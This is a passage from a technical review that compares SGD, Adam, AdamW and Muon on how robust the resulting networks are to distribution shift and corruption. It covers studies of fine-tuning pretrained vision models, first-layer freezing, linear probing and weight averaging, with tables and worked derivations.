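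The same learning-rate range may have hurt SGD in training from scratch. On RotatedMNIST, plain SGD reached at most 90.00 percent and Adam 96.40 percent. The maximum rate of 0.01 is low for plain SGD on a small network. For the batch size of 4,096 used on the Backgrounds Challenge, Goyal and colleagues' scaling rule gives a learning rate of 1.6, well above the range, though momentum values up to 0.99999 could make up for some of the difference. SGD with momentum still beat Adam on that benchmark.

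The learning-rate schedule mattered as much as the optimizer on Amazon-WILDS. With the default schedule, a linear decline, the best scores were 54.67 percent for SGD with momentum and 52.00 for Adam. With a warm-up added, in which the rate rises gradually at the start, both reached 54.67. With a cosine-shaped decline, both optimizers and AdamW reached 54.67. These scores move in steps of 1.33 points, or one review in 75, so the original gap was only two steps. On CivilComments, the gap remained under every schedule tested, but its size ranged from 3 to 12 points.

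Adam's results varied widely between seeds. In three PACS runs, Adam scored 81.20, 87.06 and 85.69 percent and SGD with momentum scored 86.47, 86.47 and 87.74, so Adam won with one of the three seeds. Three runs are too few to estimate a two-point difference, and ten runs from a single search are not independent repeats.

Changing the network or the training objective sometimes removed the gap between the optimizers. On PACS the gap was 3.1 points with ResNet-50 but 0.2 with a vision transformer, which is within the spread of the runs. Under IRM the two optimizers reached 83.06 and 83.05 percent on PACS, although Naganuma and colleagues report similar trends under IRM overall. CORAL, a method that aligns features across domains, also left almost no gap. The main results come from convolutional networks and a small language model, and the DomainBed recipe starts its ResNet-50 from ImageNet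 weights. The Backgrounds Challenge is the only large benchmark where models were trained from scratch.

Two additional tests support adaptivity as a cause. As $\delta$ increased, Adam rescaled the gradients less and its OOD accuracy approached that of SGD with momentum. Early stopping also didn't help Adam on PACS, VLCS or Office-Home, which makes it less likely that Adam overfitted merely because it trains faster. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, SGD with momentum scored only 0.83 points higher than Adam (42.89 versus 42.06 percent), and each had a spread of more than six points.

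### A problem where Adam finds the better boundary

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about adaptive methods in *The Rich and the Simple*, starting from a small problem they could solve. They argue that Adam resists simplicity bias, SGD's tendency to settle on simple predictors, and learns a richer set of features.

The data have two informative coordinates. Negative examples form one round cluster centred at $(-0.375, 0)$, and positive examples form two, centred at $(0.225, 0.3)$ and $(0.225, -0.3)$. The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well. The best classifier also uses the second coordinate, and its boundary bends around the negative cluster, close to $2x_1 + |x_2| = 0$.

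The network has one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_k a_k \max(0,\, w_k^\top x), \qquad a_k = \pm 1 .$$

The $a_k$ stay fixed, so each hidden unit always pushes the output toward the same class. The theory uses the loss $-y f(x)$, under which an input affects a unit's weights only if $w_k^\top x$ is positive.

A unit with $a_k = +1$ whose weights point ten degrees above the horizontal axis responds to nearly all of both positive clusters. The clusters' horizontal contributions to the gradient add up, while their vertical contributions almost cancel because one cluster lies above the axis and the other below. A small upward part remains, since the unit responds to slightly more of the upper cluster. When each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1, the paper's gradient formula makes the vertical part about 3 percent of the horizontal part. GD therefore moves the weights in a direction less than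 two degrees above the axis, and the unit rotates toward the axis. SignGD makes both parts the same size, so it moves the weights in a direction 45 degrees above the axis.

The units with $a_k = -1$ end up pointing left under both methods. Under signGD, their vertical steps alternate between up and down and average out. Adding up the units gives the final classifiers. GD predicts the positive class when $x_1 > 0$, and signGD when $3x_1 + |x_2| > 0$.

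The normal distribution implies that in this setting GD's straight boundary misclassifies about 0.62 percent of new examples and the bent one about 0.07 percent. The 0.55-point difference matches the gap Vasudeva and colleagues measured between GD and Adam. The bent boundary is only slightly more accurate, but it makes nearly 90 percent fewer errors.

Their proofs assume infinitely many examples and this linear loss. With 5,000 examples and ordinary cross-entropy loss, Adam again learned a bent boundary and GD a straight one, and Adam was 0.32 points more accurate. Adam's boundary was less bent with batches of 50 than with full-batch training.

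### Adam on data with misleading cues

Vasudeva and colleagues then tested datasets in which an easy feature is misleading. In one, digit 0 had a red patch and digits 1 and 2 had a green patch during training, and the test images swapped the colours. A two-layer network scored 86 percent when trained with Adam and 66.6 percent with SGD. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5 percent of test images and the Adam network on 84 percent, so the Adam network had learned a more complex rule.

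On a two-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, the misleading digit matched the label in 95 percent of training images. ResNet-18 relied heavily on the digit with both optimizers, and its worst-group accuracy was 0.81 percent with SGD and 14.17 percent with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.04 percent for SGD and 84.66 percent for Adam. The Adam network's hidden layers therefore contained more information about the pictures than the SGD network's, though its original output layer used little of it. When the digit matched the label in 99 percent of images, both networks had a worst-group accuracy near zero before retraining.

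SGD used a learning rate of 0.001 in this experiment. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger rates greatly improved accuracy on their own MNIST-CIFAR data, within a range starting at 0.001, so a higher rate might have helped SGD here too.

The optimizers were better tuned on a synthetic task with binary inputs, where each had a sweep of learning rates. One input agreed with the label 90 percent of the time, while a more complicated function of eight other inputs gave the label exactly. Adam reached 97.87 percent accuracy and SGD reached 89.58 percent. Adam learned to rely on the easy input early, then largely stopped using it. With a different initialization, the gap in accuracy shrank to less than two points, so the optimizer alone doesn't explain it.

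They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on four common benchmarks, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The MultiNLI task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, and negation words are the misleading cue. The average column weights all groups equally.

| Dataset | SGD average (%) | Adam average (%) | SGD worst group (%) | Adam worst group (%) |
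|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.74 | 86.33 | 71.95 | 73.44 |
| CelebA | 93.73 | 94.10 | 67.64 | 68.19 |
| MultiNLI | 80.17 | 81.78 | 54.38 | 67.21 |
| CivilComments | 72.99 | 83.71 | 43.72 | 69.64 |

The differences on the two image datasets are smaller than the spread across four runs. The large gains are on text. The CivilComments result contradicts Naganuma and colleagues, who found SGD with momentum 17 points ahead of Adam on that dataset.

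In each study, the losing optimizer was tuned less thoroughly. Vasudeva and colleagues tried only one learning rate for SGD on text, 0.001, and used no momentum on CivilComments. SGD's average accuracy was eleven points below Adam's, which suggests that its network was poorly trained. Their chosen rate for Adam was 0.00001, the lowest value that Naganuma and colleagues allowed. Too high a rate could explain why Adam kept a high ID accuracy in Naganuma and colleagues' study but failed on the worst group. Most comments in the dataset aren't toxic, so a network that leans toward labeling everything harmless keeps a good average while missing the toxic comments. Neither study reports enough to confirm this. Until someone tunes both optimizers over a wide range with the same network, the CivilComments results don't favor either one.

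### When extra features help and when they hurt

Aside from tuning, the two conclusions are compatible, because a network that spreads its weight over more features is more or less robust depending on which features the shift makes unreliable.

Suppose two features each equal a class signal plus independent noise of variance 1, where the signal is ±2 in the strong feature and ±1 in the weak one. A model that uses only the strong feature is $\Phi(2) = 97.7$ percent accurate, and a model that adds the two with equal weights is $\Phi(3/\sqrt2) = 98.3$ percent accurate. If the strong feature loses its signal in the test data, the first model drops to 50 percent and the second to 76 percent. If the weak feature's signal reverses sign instead, the first model stays at 97.7 percent and the second drops to 76 percent. The two models are nearly equal on ID data, but which one is more accurate under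 shift depends on the shift.

In Vasudeva and colleagues' tests, the easy and strongly learned feature fails, so preferring it hurts performance. The three-frequency regression is the opposite case, because its extra frequency carries no signal. In most of Naganuma and colleagues' benchmarks, researchers don't know which features stay predictive after the shift. SGD's small average lead there might mean that the weaker features are less reliable on average, but Naganuma and colleagues didn't measure which features their networks used.

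Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested this dependence with a different optimizer. In theory and in small experiments, SGD learns features one after another, strongest first. In a two-layer linear network started from small weights, the time GD needs to learn a component of strength $s$ is proportional to $1/s$. A simplified Muon without momentum learns all components at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first because their target strengths are smaller.

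In one experiment, each MNIST training image had an added pixel whose position gave away the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on test images without the pixel. As the pixel got brighter, Muon overtook SGD. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which is the digit's shape when the pixel is faint and the pixel itself when it is very bright. The peak accuracies come from the best point in training, as measured on those test images, so someone without such images couldn't identify that point.

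Learning in order also helped SGD find structure shared between tasks. Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear networks with seven input sources and seven output sources on only 14 of the 49 combinations, all of which required the same underlying mapping. The network trained with SGD also solved the unseen combinations. The network trained with simplified Muon fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on most of the others, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank than the four dimensions the task requires.

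Batch size can change this. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that simplified Muon learns features in parallel with full batches, but that noise from small batches restores the order from strong to weak. It attributes this to the gradient's size, which normalization removes in full-batch training but which affects the average step when the gradient is noisy. SignGD with one weight works in a similar way. If the true gradient is $g$ and the noise is normal with standard deviation $s$, the average sign is $2\Phi(g/s) - 1$. With $s = 10$, gradients of 1 and 0.01 give averages of about 0.08 and 0.0008, so the stronger feature moves about a hundred times as fast, as it does under SGD. This would also fit the less bent boundary that Vasudeva and colleagues got from Adam with small batches. A comparison of SGD with a normalizing optimizer can therefore come out differently at another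 batch size, even when the learning rates are well tuned.

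## Fine-tuning pretrained models with SGD or AdamW

Few people now train an image classifier from random weights. Most take a network already trained on a very large dataset, replace its last layer, and fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on their own smaller dataset. Training choices may affect effective robustness more during fine-tuning than anywhere else, because most of the models above the accuracy line got there by pretraining on other data, and some fell back to the line after fine-tuning. How much of that advantage remains could depend on how far the optimizer moves the pretrained weights.

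### Seven pretrained models, two optimizers

In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned seven models with SGD and AdamW. The four transformers were two CLIP models, a model trained with labels on ImageNet-21k (a larger version of ImageNet), and DINO, which was trained on ImageNet without labels. The three convolutional networks were ConvNeXt, a recent network that borrows design features from transformers, and two BiT models, which use an older residual design.

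The experiments used five datasets with natural or constructed shifts. In Living-17, the bears are black bears and sloth bears in the training images, and brown bears and polar bears in the shifted images. The DomainNet models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs. The satellite models were trained on images from around the world and tested on later images from Africa. The other two datasets were Waterbirds and the Camelyon tissue slides.

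Kumar and colleagues trained with both optimizers for the same number of epochs, tried six starting learning rates, and chose the rate by ID validation accuracy. SGD used momentum of 0.9 and no weight decay, while AdamW used its default weight decay of 0.01. The table gives averages over the five datasets, in percent. Its last column is for SGD with the first layer fixed at its pretrained weights.

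| Model | ID, SGD | ID, AdamW | OOD, SGD | OOD, AdamW | OOD, SGD with frozen first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 90.0 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 89.7 | 93.7 | 66.8 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 89.1 | 90.3 | 68.2 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 91.6 | 92.2 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
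| BiT ResNet-101 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 75.6 |

AdamW led by 1.2 points on in-distribution data and 4.0 points on shifted data. Most of that lead comes from the two CLIP models. On the other five models, AdamW's lead on shifted data averages one point. The near tie on ResNets makes the result easier to reconcile with Naganuma and colleagues, who found SGD with momentum slightly ahead of Adam mostly on a pretrained ResNet-50.

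Some of the gap between SGD and AdamW on the CLIP models comes from SGD runs that trained poorly. On DomainNet, the larger CLIP model reached 84.3 percent in-distribution accuracy with SGD and 96.9 percent with AdamW, so its 33-point gap on shifted data partly reflects SGD's lower in-distribution accuracy. For the smaller CLIP model, SGD's shifted accuracy on DomainNet had a 90 percent confidence interval of ±18 points across three runs.

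When SGD and AdamW gave nearly equal in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which one did better on shifted data depended on the dataset. On Living-17, ConvNeXt had 98.7 percent ID accuracy with SGD and 98.6 with AdamW, but SGD was more accurate on shifted data, 94.0 percent to 90.3. On Waterbirds, the same network had 99.0 percent ID accuracy with SGD and 99.5 with AdamW, and AdamW was more accurate on shifted data, 89.8 percent to 80.2. (The ID gap on Waterbirds is about 0.25 on the probit scale, and an equal increase from 80.2 percent would reach only about 86.) Kumar and colleagues observe that SGD tends to do better when the new task resembles the pretraining data, as Living-17 resembles ImageNet.

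### Freezing the first layer

To find out why AdamW did better, Kumar and colleagues measured the gradient in each layer before any fine-tuning. For layer $\ell$ they averaged its norm over the $m$ mini-batches of the training set:

$$G_\ell = \frac1m \sum_{t=1}^m \|g_\ell(B_t)\|_2 .$$

In the transformers and ConvNeXt, the first layer had a far larger gradient than the other pretrained layers. In a vision transformer, the first layer is the embedding layer, which turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. It holds about 0.7 percent of the weights in ViT-B/16, and its gradient in CLIP was about five times as large as in the other pretrained layers.

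SGD moves the embedding layer about five times as far as the other layers, so a single learning rate either overtrains the embedding layer or undertrains the rest of the network. AdamW's rescaling removes most of this imbalance.

The link between large gradients and poor SGD performance is only a correlation, so the researchers intervened on the layer directly. The results below are for CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over the five datasets.

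| Fine-tuning method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 90.0 | 67.9 |
| SGD with weight decay of 0.01 | 89.7 | 67.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 90.1 | 67.9 |
| SGD, first layer at one fifth of the learning rate | 91.7 | 75.0 |
| SGD, first layer frozen | 92.1 | 75.9 |
| AdamW | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| AdamW, first layer frozen | 92.3 | 75.5 |

Freezing the first layer, which holds less than one percent of the weights, closed the gap in shifted accuracy between SGD and AdamW. Changing weight decay or momentum made no difference. The most informative control was freezing the same layer under AdamW, which helped little. If AdamW also trained the later layers more robustly, SGD with a frozen first layer should still have trailed AdamW. Across all seven models, shifted accuracy was 76.7 percent for SGD with the frozen layer, 76.0 percent for AdamW, and 76.5 percent for AdamW with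 the frozen layer.

The gap therefore comes mainly from how far one layer moves, and the optimizer matters because it determines that distance. Freezing the layer or lowering its learning rate can give the same result with SGD.

Two results don't fit this account neatly. LARS and LAMB are optimizers that rescale the update of each whole layer, so they should also prevent one layer from moving too far, but they reached only 69.6 and 73.2 percent on shifted data. Freezing also gained about a point on the BiT ResNets, where AdamW had no advantage to explain. (In those networks, Kumar and colleagues froze the first block as well as the first layer.)

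They traced the large first-layer gradients to the pretraining optimizer. Most recent models were pretrained with AdamW, but the BiT networks were pretrained with SGD. When they pretrained the same ResNet-50 both ways, its first-layer gradient was smaller than those of the other layers after SGD and larger after AdamW. The AdamW-pretrained network scored 1.3 points higher on shifted data when fine-tuned with AdamW instead of SGD, while the SGD-pretrained network did equally well with either.

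This evidence for a mismatch between the two optimizers is weaker than the 1.3-point average gain suggests, because the whole gain comes from Waterbirds, where AdamW led SGD by 8.7 points. On the other four datasets, AdamW matched SGD or did worse. Results were much the same for a second version of the network, whose first layer cuts the image into patches. AdamW led by 7.8 points on Waterbirds and was slightly behind on average elsewhere. The gradient measurements show that the pretraining optimizer affects the first layer, but the 1.3-point gain is much smaller than the 8- to 15-point gap between SGD and AdamW on CLIP.

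### How fine-tuning distorts features

Moving pretrained weights can hurt accuracy on shifted data even when it improves ID accuracy. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained this with a linear model that predicts $v^\top Bx$. The matrix $B$ extracts features from the input $x$, and the vector $v$ is the last layer, or head. Pretraining supplies $B$, while $v$ starts from zero or from random values. Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs and $Y$ their targets. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

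$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X .$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$ and $(\nabla_B L)\,u = 0$. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data, although the same head applies to both.

A two-dimensional example shows the damage. Let the pretrained features be $B = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the correct weights be $2B = (1.2, 1.6)$. The features are perfect, so the head only needs to learn the value 2. Suppose the only training input is $(1, 0)$, with target 1.2.

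- Training only the head, known as linear probing, gives $v = 2$ and the correct weights $(1.2, 1.6)$.
- Fine-tuning both from $v = 0$ raises $v$ and the first feature weight $b_1$ together and leaves the second at 0.8. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its initial value of 0.36, so the product $vb_1$ reaches 1.2 at $b_1 \approx 1.18$ and $v \approx 1.02$. The final weights are about $(1.2, 0.81)$.

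Both models fit the training input. On the input $(0, 1)$, whose correct answer is 1.6, the fine-tuned model predicts 0.81. Stopping early wouldn't help, because $v$ never exceeds 1.02 during training. If one trains the head first and then fine-tunes everything, fine-tuning begins with $v = 2$ and no training error, so the gradient is zero and the features don't change.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear networks whose inputs have more dimensions than the training data span. Their lower bound on the error outside the training directions holds throughout fine-tuning, increases with the distance between the initial and ideal heads, and weakens as the pretrained features get worse. The proof assumes gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. SignGD, and probably Adam, would also change features outside the training directions, for the same reason that signGD moved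 the idle weight in the three-frequency regression.

They tested the prediction on ten distribution shifts. On average, fine-tuning all layers was more accurate than linear probing on in-distribution data (85.1 against 82.9 percent) but less accurate on shifted data (59.3 against 66.2). Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning beat both, with 85.7 percent on in-distribution data and 68.9 on shifted data. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3 percent on shifted data, compared with 67.1 for linear probing.

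A direct check of the mechanism was less decisive. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that ID features move more, but the shifted features moved almost as much, whereas in the linear model the features orthogonal to the training data don't move at all. Training the head before fine-tuning cut both movements to about a twentieth.

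Whether to leave the pretrained features alone depends on how good they are for the new task. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on shifted Living-17 images, with 71 percent accuracy to 66. It also won on CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small, by 92.3 to 82.7. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains and found linear probing the worst on shifted data, at 61 percent, and full fine-tuning the best, at 73. The results are similar for adversarial fine-tuning against attacks and corruptions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which covers 40 pretrained networks, reports that updating all the weights worked best overall, but that adversarially pretrained networks clearly did best when resources for fine-tuning were limited.

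Training the head before fine-tuning also narrows the gap between optimizers. When Kumar, Shen and colleagues did this with CLIP ViT-B/16, SGD reached 75.0 percent accuracy on shifted data and AdamW 75.7 percent, reducing AdamW's lead from 8.1 points to 0.7. Freezing the first layer as well raised SGD to 77.5 percent, the best average for that model. Both changes reduce how far the pretrained features move under SGD, and either one removes most of the difference between the optimizers.

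### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

These comparisons measure accuracy after training. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every epoch. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.1 as the shifted data. They also took networks pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet.

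Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, and then declined as ID accuracy kept improving. By the end, none was left on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) and ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings). The decline occurred because accuracy on the shifted data rose more slowly than the line predicts from the gain in ID accuracy.

Networks with random starting weights had no significant effective robustness at any point or learning rate tested. Among pretrained networks, peak effective robustness depended mostly on size and data, and was higher for larger networks and for those pretrained on more images or more varied ones. An extra round of training on ordinary ImageNet before CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about one point. Changing the learning rate or the loss function, or training only the last layer, made little difference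 to the pattern. Andreassen and colleagues trained with SGD unless they noted otherwise, so the study doesn't show whether Adam preserves more effective robustness.

They also tried to prevent the loss of effective robustness. One possible cause was that the network forgets what it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 to 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69 to 39 percent. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63 percent, but effective robustness still faded. Harder training examples raised effective robustness but lowered ID accuracy, and none of their schedules for phasing in such examples kept both high.

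### Learning rate and weight averaging

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found larger effects of the learning rate. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, starting from its zero-shot classifier, which labels images without fine-tuning by matching them to captions such as "a photo of a lemon." After ten epochs at learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003, two networks differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on shifted data. Because their ImageNet accuracy was so close, this gap shows that the learning rate changed effective robustness. In Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sweeps, which trained networks from scratch, the learning rate only moved models along the line relating ID to OOD accuracy.

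In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, raising the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 increased accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 8 points under distribution shift. Choosing the learning rate by in-distribution accuracy can therefore select a network that is less robust to shift. This seems to contradict Andreassen and colleagues, but they tested learning rates on CIFAR-10.1, a mild shift, while Wortsman and colleagues' shifts include sketches and ImageNet-A.

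Their remedy averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. With $\theta_0$ for the zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the new model has weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

The results below are for their largest CLIP model, in percent, with $\alpha = 0.5$ for the average.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
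|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning all layers raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 4.8 on the shifted sets. The averaged model was more accurate than the fine-tuned one on every test set, including ImageNet. Averaging adds no training compute, and the averaged model runs as fast as a single network. On six other shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, averaging raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over fine-tuning and lowered in-distribution accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

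Wortsman and colleagues also varied the number of epochs, the regularization and other settings, but none matched the combinations of ID and shifted accuracy that averaging reached. The only exception was a running mean of the weights over the course of training, which is also a form of averaging. One can try many values of $\alpha$ without training again, although picking the best one for shifted data would require shifted data.

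When only the last layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' output scores. Zero-shot CLIP tends to have wider gaps between its top scores on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model has wider gaps on ImageNet. For example, if the zero-shot model favours the right class by 3 on a sketch and the fine-tuned model favours a wrong one by 2, the average favours the right class by 0.5. When all layers change, this argument no longer holds exactly. Averaging two networks trained from different random weights gives chance accuracy. Averaging works here because accuracy stays high along the path between the two sets of weights. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the same averaging to language models that solve mathematics problems, but measured the accuracy and variety of sampled answers, not robustness to shift.

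### Whether training creates effective robustness

The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2 allows a rough comparison of Wortsman and colleagues' models. It predicts

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = 0.9225\;\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) - 0.4896, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} .$$

The zero-shot model, with 76.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet, is predicted to reach 64.7 percent on ImageNet-V2. It reached 70.5 percent, so its effective robustness is 5.8 points. The fully fine-tuned model has an effective robustness of $-0.1$ points, and the average of the two models has 1.8. These last two figures are less certain because the prediction line has to be extended to ImageNet accuracies above those of the models used to fit it. Fine-tuning removed the whole advantage on this test set, while averaging kept about a third of it and raised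 accuracy on both datasets.

This evidence suggests that training choices mainly affect how much of the pretrained model's effective robustness survives fine-tuning. In Andreassen and colleagues' experiments, networks trained from scratch never gained any effective robustness at any learning rate. The methods that helped in the other studies all keep the network closer to its pretrained weights. AdamW's advantage over SGD on CLIP fits this pattern, since SGD matched AdamW when the first layer was frozen.

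Waterbirds is harder to explain this way. A last layer trained on CLIP ViT-B/16's unchanged features reached 96.6 percent ID accuracy and 60.4 percent on shifted data. Fine-tuning all but the first layer with SGD gave 97.8 and 73.7 percent. Changing the features made the classifier rely less on the background. The pretrained features may already have held the information about the birds, and the new last layer may have used the background because it predicted the label in the training data. Vasudeva and colleagues found this pattern on MNIST-CIFAR by retraining only the last layer on balanced data. Retraining CLIP's last layer on balanced Waterbirds images would show whether fine-tuning had added anything to the features.

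## Muon against Adam and SGD, on corrupted images and in adversarial training

Most of the comparisons so far have been between SGD and Adam. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains large language models faster than either and is now commonly used to train them. Two studies from 2026 tested whether it also makes networks more robust. One trained networks on clean data and tested them on corrupted images and text, and the other used Muon for adversarial training.

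### Muon's update

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers, while Muon works with the matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average $M_t$ of the gradient and splits it by singular value decomposition, $M_t = U_t\Sigma_t V_t^\top$, into patterns whose strengths are the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma_t$. Then it sets every nonzero strength to 1:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U_t V_t^\top .$$

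Suppose the averaged gradient is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient has singular values of 2 and 0.02, which correspond to a strong pattern that responds to the sum of the two inputs and a weak pattern that responds to their difference. SGD moves the weights a hundred times as far along the strong pattern as along the weak one. SignGD replaces every entry by 1, which leaves only the strong pattern. Muon's update is the identity matrix, which contains both patterns at strength 1. Normalizing the gradient can therefore remove a weak signal or strengthen it, depending on the optimizer.

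Muon also differs from signGD on input directions that never occur in the data. If every training input is orthogonal to a direction $u$, then $M_t u = 0$, so $V_t^\top u = 0$ and the update doesn't change how the layer responds to $u$. In the three-frequency regression, the weights form a single row, so Muon reduces to gradient descent with steps of fixed length and would leave the idle weight at its initial value, whereas signGD moved it. But when a signal is present but faint, such as the high frequencies of a photograph, Muon gives it as large a step as the strongest signal.

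In practice Muon only approximates $U_tV_t^\top$, because a full decomposition at every step would cost too much. The version in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* divides $M_t$ by its overall size and then repeats the Newton–Schulz iteration

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac32 X - \tfrac12 XX^\top X ,$$

which changes each singular value $s$ to $\tfrac32 s - \tfrac12 s^3$ and pushes it toward 1. In the example, the strengths start at about 1 and 0.01. Each iteration multiplies the small one by roughly 1.5, so it reaches only 0.076 after five iterations and needs about 13 to come close to 1. With few iterations, this form of Muon narrows the gap between strong and weak patterns without closing it.

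### Corrupted images

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million weights, and ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million, on ImageNet with SGD, Adam (here meaning AdamW) and Muon. They gave each optimizer the same number of epochs and the same grid of learning rates, and for the transformer they also searched over weight decay. They chose the settings by clean validation accuracy and then trained three networks per optimizer. Muon updates only the weight matrices inside the network, so they trained the remaining weights with SGD in the Muon ResNet and with AdamW in the Muon transformer.

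The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C in percent, averaged over the five severities. The last column averages over all 15 corruptions.

| Network | Optimizer | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 23.15 | 27.19 | 37.15 | 37.75 | 31.85 |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 19.75 | 24.05 | 33.51 | 34.46 | 28.49 |
| ResNet-18 | Muon | 24.51 | 27.05 | 37.65 | 37.56 | 32.17 |
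| ViT-S | SGD | 47.78 | 39.09 | 55.91 | 53.75 | 49.22 |
| ViT-S | Adam | 54.52 | 42.35 | 61.19 | 58.54 | 54.12 |
| ViT-S | Muon | 55.91 | 43.97 | 63.37 | 60.15 | 55.84 |

On the ResNet, Muon and SGD are nearly tied. Muon's average is 0.3 points higher, with standard deviations of 0.22 for Muon and 0.13 for SGD, and SGD is slightly ahead on blur and digital corruptions. On the transformer, Muon leads Adam by 1.7 points, several times the spread between runs, and leads SGD by 6.6 points.

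The comparison is at matched budgets, and the results tables don't list clean ImageNet accuracy, so one can't tell from them how much of Muon's lead comes from robustness and how much from better accuracy overall. This matters most for the 1.7-point lead on the transformer. If accuracy on corrupted images rises about as fast as clean accuracy, a Muon network that was two points more accurate on clean images would show that whole lead without being any more robust.

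SGD beat Adam by 3.4 points on the ResNet but lost by 4.9 on the transformer. Ma and colleagues also found SGD more robust on a vision transformer, but they trained only its last layer. Ruan and colleagues trained the whole transformer with each optimizer, so their comparison is the better test of what a transformer learns under SGD. The reversal doesn't show that Adam's features are more robust, because SGD often trains transformers poorly, and lower clean accuracy alone could account for the 4.9-point gap on corrupted images.

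### Misspelled text

They also trained language models with 124 and 354 million weights on web text and tested them on text with typing errors. A fixed script made the errors by adding, dropping or swapping letters inside words, or by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They left out SGD because it doesn't train such models effectively. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

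On the smaller model, the average perplexity was 39.70 with Adam and 37.89 with Muon. On the larger one, trained only once per optimizer, it was 33.64 with Adam and 31.92 with Muon.

Muon's relative gain on the smaller model was 4.6 percent for added letters, 4.5 percent for dropped letters and keyboard slips, and 4.7 percent for swaps. On the larger model it was between 5.0 and 5.2 percent for every type. One would expect gains this uniform if Muon's models simply predicted all text better, damaged or not. The tables don't include perplexity on the clean text, which would settle whether they do.

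### Margins and effective rank

To explain the robustness, Ruan and colleagues measured the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. At the last layer of ViT-S, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. They computed margins for earlier layers by fitting a linear readout to each, and Muon's were the largest in most layers. The main text describes these as margins on corrupted data, and the appendix as margins on clean data. If they come from clean data, they can't show how much corruption reduces the margin.

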